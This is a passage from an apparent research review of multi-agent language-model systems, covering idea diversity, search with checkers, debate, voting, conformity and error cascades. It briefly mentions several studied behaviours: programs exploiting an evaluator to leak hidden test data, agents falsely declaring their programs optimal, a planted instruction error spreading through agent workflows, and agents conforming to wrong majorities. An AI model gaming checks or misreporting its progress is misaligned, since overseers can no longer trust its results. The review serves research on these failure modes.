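Kong and colleagues tried 13 kinds of intervention, and none reliably produced a wider range of coherent ideas. They usually tested each kind in three 200-round conversations per model. Some interventions changed only settings or prompts, for example by allowing longer messages, removing long-term memory or giving the agents detailed personas. Others changed the system more deeply, for example by combining different models, using models with fewer safety restrictions or inserting unrelated text every 30 rounds.

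Reinforcement learning can raise measured diversity without producing useful ideas. Researchers trained a small Qwen model with a reward for moving away from what it had already said. The distance between separate conversations rose significantly. Each conversation also moved far from its start, but only in the early rounds. The agents had learned to repeat nonsense, which differed from run to run.

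Instructions to brainstorm could also backfire. In one version, the three agents acted as an explorer who opened new directions, a critic, and a "branch keeper" who prevented premature agreement. Separate conversations became significantly more alike in three of four models. The prompts may have caused this directly by telling every agent that it was an AI researcher, which gave all the runs a common subject that the original conversations lacked.

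With three runs per model, the study could easily have missed moderate improvements. A prompt that told agents to avoid the themes and formats of earlier rounds increased the distance from the start in all four models, by 0.02 to 0.09. The largest gain was for GPT-4-mini, whose usual distance was only about 0.12. None of these gains was significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but their consistency makes the prompt worth testing with more runs. The prompt didn't make separate conversations less alike, and for GPT-5.6 Luna it made them significantly more alike.

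### When contact widens the range

Some results show interaction adding variety. Within Chen and colleagues' sessions, the ideas grew further apart from round to round. Kong and colleagues compared groups of three agents with a single agent that kept reading its own output. Separate runs of the groups differed significantly more from one another than separate runs of the single agent with GPT-5.6 Luna and Phi-4, but not with the other two models.

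Interaction seems more likely to help when the agents differ from one another. In *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026), two models brainstormed separately on tasks such as stories, haiku and suggestions for holiday benefits, and then each wrote a final answer from the combined ideas. Pairs with more similar internal representations of text produced less novel work.

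Chen and colleagues tested this with teams that combined DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. On five topics, mixing models raised the Vendi score of interdisciplinary teams from 2.20 to 2.94, but junior peers scored slightly lower than with DeepSeek-V3 alone. When they repeated the junior-peer test on all 20 topics, the mixed teams scored 3.40 against 2.76 and were ahead on 19 topics. The larger test is more reliable because the first had only half as many proposals per topic, which tends to lower the Vendi score.

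Kong and colleagues found no such benefit. Conversations among GPT-4-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Phi-4 stayed as close to their starting point as conversations among copies of one model, and separate runs became more alike. A research topic may give different models something to disagree about, such as which method is promising, whereas a conversation with no set topic makes little use of their different knowledge.

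### Group structure or repetition

Chen and colleagues attribute the loss of variety mainly to the structure of the interaction (who influences whom, and with what authority) rather than to a weakness in the models. Kong and colleagues instead suspect that it comes from how language models generate text when their own output is repeatedly fed back to them.

Their strongest evidence comes from an agent that talked to itself, where deference to others can't explain the narrowing. Its distance from its starting point levelled off much as it did in groups of three, with no significant difference in any of four models. In a separate test, the researchers reduced Llama 3 8B's tendency to agree with people by 58% by altering its internal activity, but the conversations stayed just as narrow.

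Kong and colleagues suggest induction heads as a possible mechanism. These components of a language model detect earlier occurrences of the current word and make whatever followed it more likely to come next. A phrase that has appeared often therefore becomes more likely to recur, and each recurrence adds another copy to the context. In Llama 3 8B, the word that had usually followed before was the model's top prediction in 61% of the cases examined. This shows that repetition reinforces itself to some extent, but the researchers didn't test whether conversations would stay varied with the induction heads disabled.

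One of their tests fits poorly with the idea that rereading old text causes the narrowing. If it does, removing the long-term memory should reduce the narrowing, but with GPT-4-mini it made separate conversations significantly more alike. The agents could still see the most recent rounds, so the test doesn't rule the idea out.

The experiments also differ so much that both explanations could be right.

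| | Chen and colleagues | Kong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | a research proposal on a given topic | usually conversation without a topic |
| Length | 5 rounds | mostly 200 to 1,000 rounds |
| Outside information | search of published papers | none in most tests |
| Main measure | variety among proposals from separate sessions | distance from the start of a conversation, and between conversations |

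Discussions in Chen and colleagues' study last five rounds, while Kong and colleagues' conversations run for hundreds, with the first ten serving only as a starting point. Repetition that builds up over hundreds of rounds therefore can't be the main reason some five-round teams produce narrower proposals than others. The advantage of one team structure over another after five rounds may also disappear after 500. Chen and colleagues concede that habits from training can narrow the output of a model such as GPT-5.1 whatever the structure of the group. But that model's score depended strongly on the prompt, at 1.66 with interdisciplinary experts and 2.87 with junior peers.

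An experiment that separated the two accounts would use one model, one set of research topics and the same total amount of text in four conditions:

1. **Fresh start:** an agent writes each idea without seeing any earlier ones.
2. **Monologue:** one agent reads everything it has written so far.
3. **Conversation:** three agents read one another's messages, with a leader in some groups and none in others.
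4. **Borrowed transcript:** an agent reads messages from a different session on the same topic, whose authors can't respond to it.

If repetition is the main cause, the monologue and the conversation should narrow equally, both should be less varied than the fresh starts, and clearing the context should restore variety. If group structure is the main cause, the conversations should be narrower than the monologues, and groups with a leader narrower still. The borrowed transcript would show whether reading other agents' text is enough to cause narrowing or the agents have to respond to one another. Measuring all four conditions after five rounds and again after several hundred would show whether the cause changes as a conversation goes on.

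## Search where results can be checked

Kong and colleagues' agents had only their own judgement to tell a good idea from nonsense. Many search problems come with a checker, a procedure that accepts, rejects or scores a result regardless of what the agents think of it. Programmers use test suites, which run a program on inputs with known correct outputs. Mathematicians can use a proof checker such as Lean, which accepts a proof only if every step follows logically. In engineering, the checker may be a measurement, such as how many processor cycles a program takes.

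A group that can check its answers needs only one agent to find a right one, whereas a group without a checker has to choose by agreement and can easily lose a right answer that only one agent holds. If each of ten independent agents has a 10% chance of proving a theorem, at least one will succeed 65% of the time, but a majority will succeed only about once in every 7,000 times the group tries. Wrong ideas waste only the effort of producing and checking them, so variety does little harm. The main danger is that several agents will make the same attempt.

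An unreliable checker weakens this advantage. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) studied automated searches for programs that combine several model calls to answer competition maths questions. The scores varied so much between runs that the searches tended to select lucky candidates. On a separate set of questions, all the selected programs did worse than a simple majority vote. Programs can also exploit a checker. *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) restricts what its evaluator returns so that programs can't use error messages to reveal hidden test data.

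### Ten approaches and ten agents

Suppose a problem has ten possible approaches, one of which is right, and ten agents each choose an approach without consulting the others. If an agent picks approach i with probability pᵢ, N agents will try an average of

Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᴺ]

different approaches, because (1 − pᵢ)ᴺ is the chance that nobody picks approach i. If the agents choose evenly, they cover about 6.5 approaches. If each has a 60% chance of picking the same favourite and divides the rest evenly among the other nine, they cover about 4.3. It would take 21 agents with this habit to cover as many approaches as ten that choose evenly.

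Duplication can be useful, because the favourite approach may be the most likely to be right and a sound approach can fail on the first try. The table assumes that the favourite has a 60% chance of being right and that the other nine approaches share the remaining 40% equally. The last two columns show the chance that at least one agent solves the problem.

| How ten agents choose | Approaches covered | Right approach always works | Right approach works one time in five |
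|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly at random | 6.5 | 65% | 18% |
| 60% chance of the favourite | 4.3 | 75% | 47% |
| One agent on each | 10 | 100% | 20% |
| All on the favourite | 1 | 60% | 54% |

Assigning one agent to each approach is best when a single attempt shows whether the approach works. When attempts often fail even though the approach is good, several agents should try the most promising approach.

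### A search for software flaws

Searching for security flaws suits a large group, because agents can examine different code without relying on one another's work. In an experiment published in August 2026, Anthropic had 45 agents running on Claude Mythos Preview look for flaws in 15 open-source projects. The agents all had the same prompt and shared a forum. They reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided whether each flaw was real and new. For comparison, Anthropic assigned sections of the code to independent agents.

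| | Agents with a forum | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 266 | 21 |
| Tokens used | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Tokens per flaw | about 100,000 | about 310,000 |

The agents with a forum used a third as many tokens per flaw found as the independent agents. However, about half of the flaws the forum agents found were outside the core directories where Anthropic had told the independent agents to look. Within those directories, the two groups used a similar number of tokens per flaw.

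The agents with a forum and the independent agents found 275 flaws in total, but only 12 of these appeared in both sets. The agents with a forum missed nine of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found, which is good evidence that the two methods complement each other. The experiment also showed that a large group could keep finding new flaws at a roughly constant rate.

The comparison can't show whether the forum helped, because the agents with a forum could also look wherever they expected to find flaws, and that freedom may explain their advantage. They built tools and specialized in different kinds of flaw, but they might have done so without communicating. A fairer test would give a second group the same freedom and number of tokens, but no forum. The final judge was an AI agent, a less certain check than a test suite or a proof checker.

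Coordination was harder when the agents' work had to fit together. Anthropic had groups of up to 80 agents build a computer game for 12 hours, and all the games were bad. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents proposed hundreds of conflicting changes and merged few of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of their changes, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and merged most of their work.

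### When agents build on one another's programs

Two studies used a programming exercise from Anthropic in which the goal is to make a program run in as few processor cycles as possible. In *CORAL* (2026), Qu, Zheng and colleagues gave four agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 a shared folder of programs, notes and tools. The agents reached 1,103 cycles, compared with 1,350 for a single agent. But they submitted 596 programs, while the single agent submitted 56, so the extra work could explain much of the gain.

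A second comparison partly addresses this. On three tasks, including the cycle-reduction exercise, four connected agents did better than the best of four independent runs. In that exercise, 66% of new records came from programs that built on another agent's work. This suggests that useful discoveries spread through sharing, although agents probably also chose the strongest programs to build on.

The four agents still overlapped considerably. By Qu and colleagues' figures for this exercise, two agents had on average 43% of their combined strategy keywords in common. If the lists were equally long, about 60% of one agent's keywords also appeared in the other's. They nevertheless report that more than half of each agent's keywords were unique.

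Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Stateless Language Agents*, found clearer cases of duplication when they ran the CORAL system themselves. In one run, two agents added the same feature to the same program and got the same score. Both then worked on the next feature, even though one had posted a note claiming it. In another run, the last improvement came after 231 million tokens, but the agents went on to use a billion, repeatedly declaring that their programs were already optimal.

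Removing contact altogether doesn't prevent duplication either. *Learning to Share* (2026) notes that independent agents keep rediscovering the same intermediate steps.

Zhang and colleagues' own system, tested with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, has an "Advisor" agent that reads a summary of all the results and assigns experiments to the other agents, which can't see one another's programs. Removing the assignments reduced progress over the next 100 million tokens by 10% to 84% in four comparisons on two tasks. The Advisor used less than 0.6% of the tokens.

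Giving the workers access to all the programs and the full record of experiments also seemed to do harm. One billion-token run with this access ended at 1,336 cycles, compared with an average of 1,112 over three normal runs. But each worker also had much more to read, so the long context may have done more harm than copying did.

These results are consistent with the finding that sharing helped Qu and colleagues' agents. In Zhang and colleagues' system, a worker that received a new direction started from the best program any worker had found, so successes still spread. The difference is that the Advisor decided what each worker tried next. Zhang and colleagues didn't test workers that shared nothing.

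Dividing the search among more workers mostly saved time. With a billion tokens, groups of 1, 3, 7 and 15 workers all finished between 1,107 and 1,113 cycles, but 15 workers took about 15 hours and one worker took 98. On four larger programming tasks, the best number of workers varied, but each setting was run only once, so some of that variation is probably chance.

### Evolving programs on separate islands

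Another way to limit duplication is to divide the search into islands, groups of candidate programs that develop mostly in isolation. Two systems made language-model searches of this kind well known. FunSearch (2023) found new constructions in combinatorics and a rule for packing items into bins, and AlphaEvolve (2025) extended the method to designing algorithms and improving computer systems. A typical search works as follows:

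1. The software creates several islands, often starting all of them with the same program.
2. On each island, it selects one or more programs, usually favouring those with high scores, and asks a language model to modify or combine them.
3. An evaluator runs the new program and scores it. The island keeps the best programs, often the best of each type, so that a strong long program doesn't displace a strong short one.
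4. Every so often, copies of an island's best programs migrate to a neighbouring island.
5. If an island stops improving, the software may reset it with programs from elsewhere.

Migration is a form of coupling, with the usual trade-off between spreading good ideas and preserving alternatives.

Current systems handle this in different ways. *RankEvolve* (2026) prevents a program from migrating twice, so that the islands don't fill with duplicates. When *Evo-B&B* (2026) resets an island, the island keeps its own best program and receives the best one overall, plus two programs that perform well but behave differently, taken from other islands. *AdaEvolve* (2026) instead adds a new island when all the existing ones have stalled.

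### How many islands, and how much migration

*AdaEvolve* includes one of the few tests that vary the number of islands. The two tasks were fitting 26 circles into a square to maximize the sum of their radii and filtering noise from a signal. Higher scores are better, and each figure is the mean of three runs.

| Islands | Circle packing | Signal processing |
|---|---|---|
| Always 2 | 2.619 | 0.551 |
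| Always 5 | 2.589 | 0.609 |
| More added when progress stalls | 2.629 | 0.718 |

Two islands did better on one task and five did better on the other, but the signal-processing scores with five islands varied so much that chance could explain the difference. The 0.718 figure may also overstate the adaptive version's performance, because it matches the best of three GPT-5 runs in the paper's main results, and those three runs averaged 0.698.

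Other researchers removed islands or changed how much they exchanged:

- In *Adaptive Graph-of-Islands Evolution for Automatic Feature Engineering with LLMs* (2026), merging all the islands into one pool did the most harm. Migration at fixed intervals was also worse than migration triggered when an island stalled.
- *A Blueprint for Self-Evolving Coding Agents in Vehicle Aerodynamic Drag Prediction* (2026) reports unstable results with DeepSeek-R1 after disabling island migration. One run produced no valid program until step 300.
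- In *Rethinking Code Similarity for Automated Algorithm Design with LLMs* (2026), results on one task improved steadily as the chance of combining programs from different islands rose from 0 to 0.5, the highest value tested.

These results favour separate islands with some exchange, but they don't show what rate of exchange works well in general. The researchers also removed parts from systems designed around those parts, which can make the parts look more necessary than they would be in a simpler system.

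In a much larger study, *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026) compared 30 search methods on 12 combinations of model and mathematical problem, generating over 3.1 million model outputs. They started with a simple baseline that always modified the best program found so far, then added the components of OpenEvolve, an open-source system that follows AlphaEvolve, ending with multiple islands.

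The complete versions ranked lowest, and one had an estimated 3% chance of beating the baseline on most of the 12 combinations. The best method occasionally went back to a random earlier program, but its advantage wasn't statistically reliable after correction for the number of methods tested. The study didn't vary islands alone, and its models were fairly small, with 3 to 120 billion parameters. It still shows that variety has a drawback when the budget is fixed, because attempts spent on a weak program could have improved the best one.

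Independent sampling can also compete with evolutionary search. Gideoni and colleagues compared it with ShinkaEvolve, an island-based system, on nine mathematical problems, using Gemini 2.5 models and $20 per problem. Independent samples matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems. A simple sequential method, which showed the model a random selection of earlier working programs, did so on six. They ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, so these counts are rough.

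Changing the problem or the agents' tools sometimes mattered more than the search method. When Gideoni and colleagues reformulated one problem, all three methods improved its bound from 0.3521 to 0.3482, where lower is better. Peng and colleagues kept the number of islands at three but let each island's agent run its own experiments before submitting a program. On a bin-packing task with three 2026 models, this reduced the excess over a theoretical minimum from 5.5–6.3% to 3.4–4.5%. The experiments made each run several times as expensive, but agents that ran experiments still did better at equal cost on this task.

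### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The largest published example of an agent team in mathematics is OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In September 2026, its agents proved that a smoothly moving fluid under a smooth outside force can reach infinite speed in a finite time. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) partly describes how the agents worked.

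OpenAI divided the agents into groups whose members could communicate. Some groups tried to prove that the flow always stays smooth, and others that it can break down. Staff encouraged the groups to explore different approaches. They later used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group, and wrote new prompts based on them. The group that found the proof received this kind of guidance and had about 10,000 agents working at once. This resembles a search on islands, with staff deciding when ideas should move between groups.

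The proof took 88 hours, 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens. The agents sent about one message for every 48,000 tokens, so they probably did most of their work between messages. GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to verify the proof in Lean. OpenAI says Lean confirmed the result, but it isn't clear whether formal checks also guided the search.

OpenAI hasn't disclosed who could read whose messages within the group, whether some agents assigned work to others, or how they avoided duplicating one another's attempts. It also hasn't reported a comparison with agents that couldn't communicate, so the success doesn't show that interaction helped.

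Several other factors could have been decisive. The model was considerably more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and during the work OpenAI replaced it with a version that had been trained further. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the work cost millions of dollars. Staff also gave the agents the solution to a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. A team of nearly 100 agents had solved that problem in about 50 hours, again with no reported comparison.

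Communication could plausibly help with a long proof, because one agent can build on an intermediate result that another has proved. But evidence from smaller teams doesn't settle whether it does. Qu and colleagues found that four connected agents running on MiniMax M2.5 did 0.15% to 7.9% better than one on six mathematical optimization tasks. The four agents also submitted 1.4 to 8.4 times as many programs, so the gains may have come from the extra attempts rather than from communication. The researchers' comparison with independent runs didn't include any of these tasks.

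## Debate, voting and the spread of errors

Most questions have no automatic checker, so a group that needs a single answer has to choose it by discussion, vote or both. When every agent can read the whole question and none has private evidence, discussion can spread a correct argument to agents that missed it, but it can spread a mistake just as easily.

### How multi-agent debate works

Yilun Du and colleagues popularized multi-agent debate in 2023. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, describe the procedure as follows:

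1. Each agent answers the question alone and explains its reasoning.
2. Each agent reads the others' answers and explanations, then gives an updated answer.
3. The agents repeat the second step for a fixed number of rounds, usually two or three.
4. The answer that most agents give at the end becomes the group's answer.

Du and colleagues reported that debate improved accuracy on arithmetic and reasoning problems. An agent that had made a mistake could, in principle, recognize a correct solution when it read one. But the procedure combines a discussion with a vote, so comparing it with a single agent doesn't show which of the two helped.

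### Debate compared with a simple vote

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, separated the effect of debate from that of voting by also counting the votes before any discussion. They gave groups of five agents seven tests, including arithmetic, school maths, medicine and formal logic. The table shows average accuracy.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.0% | 62.0% |
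| Debate through a central agent, two rounds | 65.5% | 60.9% |
| Debate among all agents, two rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Debate among all agents, five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Vote on first answers | 76.9% | 72.4% |

Voting without debate did best with both models, and longer debates did worse than short ones. But with Qwen, the advantage of voting came entirely from arithmetic and school maths. On the other five tests, two rounds of debate averaged 70.3% and voting averaged 69.1%. With Llama, voting was still ahead on those five tests, by 66.1% to 64.7%.

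The difference nearly disappeared with a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B. On school maths, one agent scored 75.7%, debate 94.0% and the vote 94.3%. On medical questions, when the agents had different personas, such as doctor and psychologist, debate scored slightly higher than the vote, 84.2% against 82.4%. These models all date from 2024, so the exact figures are a poor guide to current models.

### Why debate might change nothing on average

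Choi and colleagues explain the results with a model in which each agent's belief works like an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each possible answer. To answer, the agent draws a ball at random and puts it back. After reading the group's answers, it adds one ball for each answer it has read. If *a* of its *s* balls stand for the right answer, and *c* of the *n* answers it reads are right, its new chance of answering correctly is

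(a + c) / (s + n).

Suppose five agents each start with three balls for the right answer and two for a wrong one, so each is right 60% of the time. Each then reads all five answers, including its own, and adds a ball for each. On average, three of the five are right, so the agent's chance of being right stays at (3 + 3)/(5 + 5) = 60%. If four happen to be right, its chance rises to 70%, and if only two are, it falls to 50%. The gains and losses balance out, so the agent's expected accuracy stays at 60% however long the debate lasts. Mathematicians call a process with this property a martingale.

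In this example, a vote on the first answers is right 68.3% of the time, for the reason given by the jury theorem. After one round of debate, all five agents have added the same balls, so they are more likely to be right or wrong together, and a second vote is right 66.7% of the time. This small predicted loss from debate roughly matches the results of most of the tests.

Voting can work even when agents are usually wrong. Choi and colleagues prove that if each voter is more likely to pick the right answer than any other single answer, a large enough group of independent voters will almost certainly choose it. An agent that is right 40% of the time and picks each of two wrong answers 30% of the time meets this condition.

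### When the prediction fails

The result holds only if the agents that an agent reads are, on average, as accurate as it is. When a strong agent and weaker ones read each other, the strong agent should get worse on average and the weaker ones should improve.

The model also assumes that agents count answers and ignore explanations. In a real debate, average accuracy rises if correct explanations are more persuasive than wrong ones and falls if they are less persuasive. Mansuri and colleagues measured this difference as a net correction rate, γ, which is zero in the neutral case. On one set of multi-step questions, γ was negative for every model they tested, so agents that reconsidered tended to get worse. Each agent in that experiment held only some of the clues, so the same models might do better if every agent saw the full question.

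Some of Choi and colleagues' own results don't look neutral either. On arithmetic, one Qwen agent was right 81% of the time, and a vote on the agents' first answers was right 99% of the time. If debate had only made the agents agree at random, the accuracy of the final vote should have fallen between these figures. After five rounds it was 67%, so the discussion must have moved the agents toward wrong answers. For Llama, the final vote was right 85% of the time, which is between the 73% for one agent and the 89% for the first vote.

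### Switching from right to wrong

Wynn and colleagues studied how agents change their answers during a debate. They ran two rounds of debate in each of the ten possible groups of three made up from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The table compares the votes before and after the debate.

| Test | Groups that improved | Groups that got worse | Average change (points) | Range (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
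| Common sense (CommonSenseQA) | 0 | 10 | −3.4 | −8.0 to −0.8 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 3 | 7 | −3.4 | −12.0 to +5.6 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 6 | 4 | +0.3 | −6.8 to +4.4 |

Many of the smaller changes are within the margin of error. Groups of three agents running GPT-4o-mini, the strongest model, changed by less than one point on every test. The group with one agent of each model improved most, from 57.8% to 63.4% on general knowledge. But GPT-4o-mini alone scored 82.6% on the same test, so that group would have done much better by using only GPT-4o-mini's answers.

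Among agents that changed their answers, more went from right to wrong than from wrong to right. This doesn't necessarily mean that wrong arguments were more convincing, because an accurate group has more right answers to lose. If a share *p* of the agents start out right, accuracy falls whenever

p × (chance that a right agent switches) > (1 − p) × (chance that a wrong agent corrects itself).

When 80% of agents are right, a wrong agent must be four times as likely to correct itself as a right agent is to switch to a wrong answer, or accuracy will fall. When 40% are right, it need only be two-thirds as likely. The same switching rates can therefore raise accuracy in a weak group and lower it in a strong one.

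Agents were most likely to abandon a right answer when nobody else in the group agreed with it. Wynn and colleagues tried to prevent this by telling agents they would be rewarded for correct answers. The instruction didn't significantly reduce switches from right to wrong answers, and in many cases they became more common.

Agents also change their answers without reading anything new, and Wynn and colleagues didn't measure how often. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) measured this for GPT-4o. On difficult multiple-choice questions, agents changed about 37% of their answers when they reconsidered alone, 47% after seeing only the others' answers, and 51% after also reading the others' reasoning. More than half of the answers that changed after an agent saw the others' choices also changed when it reconsidered alone.

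A stricter measure counts only answers that an agent kept when it reconsidered them and then changed to match a peer's. By this measure, agents conformed 29% of the time. Social influence was therefore substantial, but much of what looks like persuasion in a debate is instability in the agents' own answers. On one set of science questions, separate calls to GPT-4o with the same prompt gave different answers in 22% of comparisons.

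### Conforming to a wrong majority

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines matched another in length, after several actors had given the same wrong answer. The participants went along with the actors in about 32% of these trials. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) uses this rate as the baseline for a similar test in which a model sees seven peers choose the same wrong option.

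Dolan reports that in *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents* (Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia, 2026), AI models that answered simple visual questions perfectly on their own gave wrong answers when a group did so first. The models conformed more when the prompt described the group as scientists or judges.

By contrast, *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) reports no measurable conformity in any model when the prompt didn't mention Asch. Llama 3.1 8B gave the right answer in all 120 trials. Naming the experiment made no difference to the Llama models but had a large effect on gpt-oss-120B. When the prompt also gave it an agreeable persona, that model conformed in 97% of trials on the original task and 86% on a different one. It had probably recognized the experiment and produced the expected outcome, so a test that resembles Asch's too closely may measure a model's knowledge of psychology.

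Part of the disagreement may come from how plausible the wrong answer is. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) asked models to choose a word, repeated each question hundreds of times, and measured how a unanimous group changed the mix of answers. The models conformed most readily to words they sometimes chose without the group. They often conformed to words with a similar meaning, but almost never to words with a very different meaning. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) similarly cites a strong relationship between an agent's confidence in its first answer and whether it later conforms.

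If this pattern extends to factual questions, a group is most likely to mislead an agent that is undecided between two reasonable options. The pattern can't explain Bellina and colleagues' results, since their models had no trouble with the questions when answering alone. The two studies also used different models and prompts, and either could explain the difference in results.

### Information cascades

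Agents can agree on a wrong answer even if none of them prefers to conform and each makes the best use of what it knows. This can happen when they answer one after another and see only the earlier answers, not the reasons behind them.

Suppose each agent has a private hunch about a question with two possible answers, and each hunch is right 70% of the time. The first agent follows its hunch. The second does too, because if its hunch contradicts the first answer, the evidence is tied and it trusts its own. If the first two answers are the same, the third agent should repeat that answer whatever its own hunch, since two hunches outweigh one. The fourth agent knows this, so it learns nothing from the third answer and faces the same choice. Every later agent also copies the first two, a pattern economists call an information cascade.

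The first two agents are both right 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7), both wrong 9% of the time, and split 42% of the time. After a split, the next two agents are in the same position as the first two. The chance that the group eventually locks onto the wrong answer is therefore

0.09 / (0.49 + 0.09) = 15.5%.

Adding more agents doesn't reduce this figure, because those who join after the cascade has begun contribute no new information. If 25 agents with equally accurate hunches vote independently, the majority is wrong only 1.7% of the time. Copies of one model would do worse because they share many mistakes, but voting independently would still avoid the errors caused by speaking in order.

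Joining the cascade is sensible for each later agent, because it will be right about 84% of the time, compared with 70% if it follows its own hunch. The group loses accuracy because nobody learns what the later agents would have said alone. Taking a vote after the cascade doesn't recover their hunches, since nearly all the votes are copies of earlier answers.

Errors can also spread between agents working together on a task. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) tracks how many other agents in a workflow adopt an error planted in the first agent's instructions. In workflows where each agent passes its output to the next, the error advanced one agent at a time. Where agents hear from several others, repetition makes adoption more likely. If an agent has a 30% chance of accepting an error from any one source, it has a 66% chance of accepting it after hearing it independently from three (1 − 0.7³). The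 false belief in the July 2026 incident at OpenAI also spread between agents, on what *Peer pressure works on AI agents* (Laurmaa, 2026) calls a makeshift message board.

### Teams that divide the work

In a debate, all the agents work on the same question, so one can correct another. Many practical systems instead give each agent a different part of a task, and the result depends on all the parts. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) points out that such a team has no spare copies to correct its errors. If five agents are each right 90% of the time, a majority vote is right 99% of the time when they answer the same question independently. But if each does one of five necessary parts, the whole job is right only 59% of the time.

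*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six practical tests, using the same computing budget for each. The agents ran on nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

- **Independent:** the agents work alone, and the software joins their outputs together.
- **Decentralized:** all the agents discuss the task with one another.
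- **Centralized:** a coordinator assigns work and checks the results.
- **Hybrid:** the agents have a coordinator and can also talk among themselves.

The best arrangement depended heavily on the task. The table gives average success rates.

| Task | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| Web research | 32% | 35% | 21% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 66% | 56% |
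| Fixing software | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | 35% | 17% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents: one can read company filings while another follows the news and a third studies the company's operations. In the Minecraft task, however, each step depends on the previous one. To craft a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and made the wall. A team assigned the recipe to one agent and had another check an inventory that everyone could already see, which used up the budget without making progress on the wall.

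Across all the tests, the teams did 0.3% worse than single agents on average. Kim and colleagues suggest as a rule of thumb that adding agents tends to reduce performance when one agent already succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The rule was right for 15 of 16 combinations of model and test on software and command-line tasks, but the teams that did better on office tasks were an exception. The statistical evidence for the rule is weaker than the paper implies. After a correction for similarities between results on the same test, the clearest remaining effect was that tasks easy for one agent were also easy for teams, and the evidence that adding agents does harm was only suggestive.

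### What "17 times the errors" means

The study's best-known finding is that independent agents "amplify" errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times in centralized teams. These numbers aren't ratios of failure rates, because a single agent failed 53% of the time on average, and even a team that always failed would have only 1.9 times that rate.

| Arrangement | Success rate | Failures relative to one agent | Reported amplification |
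|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 1 | 1 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Decentralized | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Centralized | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

Kim and colleagues define the amplification figure as an estimate of the extra work that coordination failures cause, based on the text the agents produced. They put the increase in failures at a factor of about 1.1 to 1.3, slightly higher than the average success rates imply. The amplification figure didn't help predict a team's performance once they accounted for the team's other characteristics.

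The results for independent agents also do not count against voting, because the software in that condition joined the agents' outputs without comparing them or taking a vote. An error by any agent could therefore end up in the final answer.

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) proves that if nobody reviews the work, and one undetected error is enough to spoil the result, a team of *n* agents can fail at most *n* times as often as one agent. With four agents that each fail 10% of the time, the factor is 3.4. The paper compares the theorem with the 17.2 and 4.4 figures, but these measure something else and can't confirm it. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* objects that Kim and colleagues' statistical model doesn't separate the effect of a team's structure from that of the task's size.

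### Comparing the remedies

The best-supported remedy is to collect every agent's answer before any agent reads another's. This prevents cascades, and in Choi and colleagues' main comparison it gave the highest average accuracy with the least computation, since the agents answered only once. It works only when a program can count matching answers. For a summary or a plan, someone has to decide which answers are equivalent.

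Agents that debate can make fewer errors if the majority's answer guides their revisions. Choi and colleagues tested two such rules with Qwen2.5-7B. Under one, an agent whose answer matched the previous round's majority had to keep it. Under the other, each agent had a 30% chance of adopting the majority's answer. After five rounds, average accuracy was about 71% without the rules and 75% and 76% with them. Voting on the agents' first answers, with no debate, gave 76.9%, so the rules mainly recovered accuracy that debate had lost.

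Weighting votes by confidence is promising in theory. If agents make independent errors on a question with two options, the best weight for an agent that is right with probability *p* is log(p/(1 − p)). An agent that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2, and one that is right 70% of the time gets 0.85, so two 70% agents can't outvote one 90% agent as they could in a simple majority vote. This works only if we know how reliable each agent is, and an agent's tone is a poor guide to that. Wynn and colleagues, who recommend such weighting but didn't test it, cite an experiment in which a model acting as judge often chose a confident, emotional falsehood over a calmly stated truth.

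A separate verifier can help if it recognizes correct answers. To estimate the largest possible gain, Choi and colleagues used the answer key to stop agents from abandoning correct answers. Average accuracy after five rounds rose to 83%, well above the accuracy of voting. A real verifier doesn't have the answer key, so it will sometimes stop agents from abandoning a wrong answer.

In Kim and colleagues' experiments, teams whose members or coordinator checked the work made 22.7% fewer factual errors than single agents. Coordinators were somewhat better than peers at catching contradictions and omissions, and equally good at catching numerical mistakes. Even so, teams with a coordinator completed slightly fewer tasks than decentralized teams and took almost four times as many turns as a single agent. The coordinators also assigned the work, so the study didn't test a verifier that only checks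 answers.
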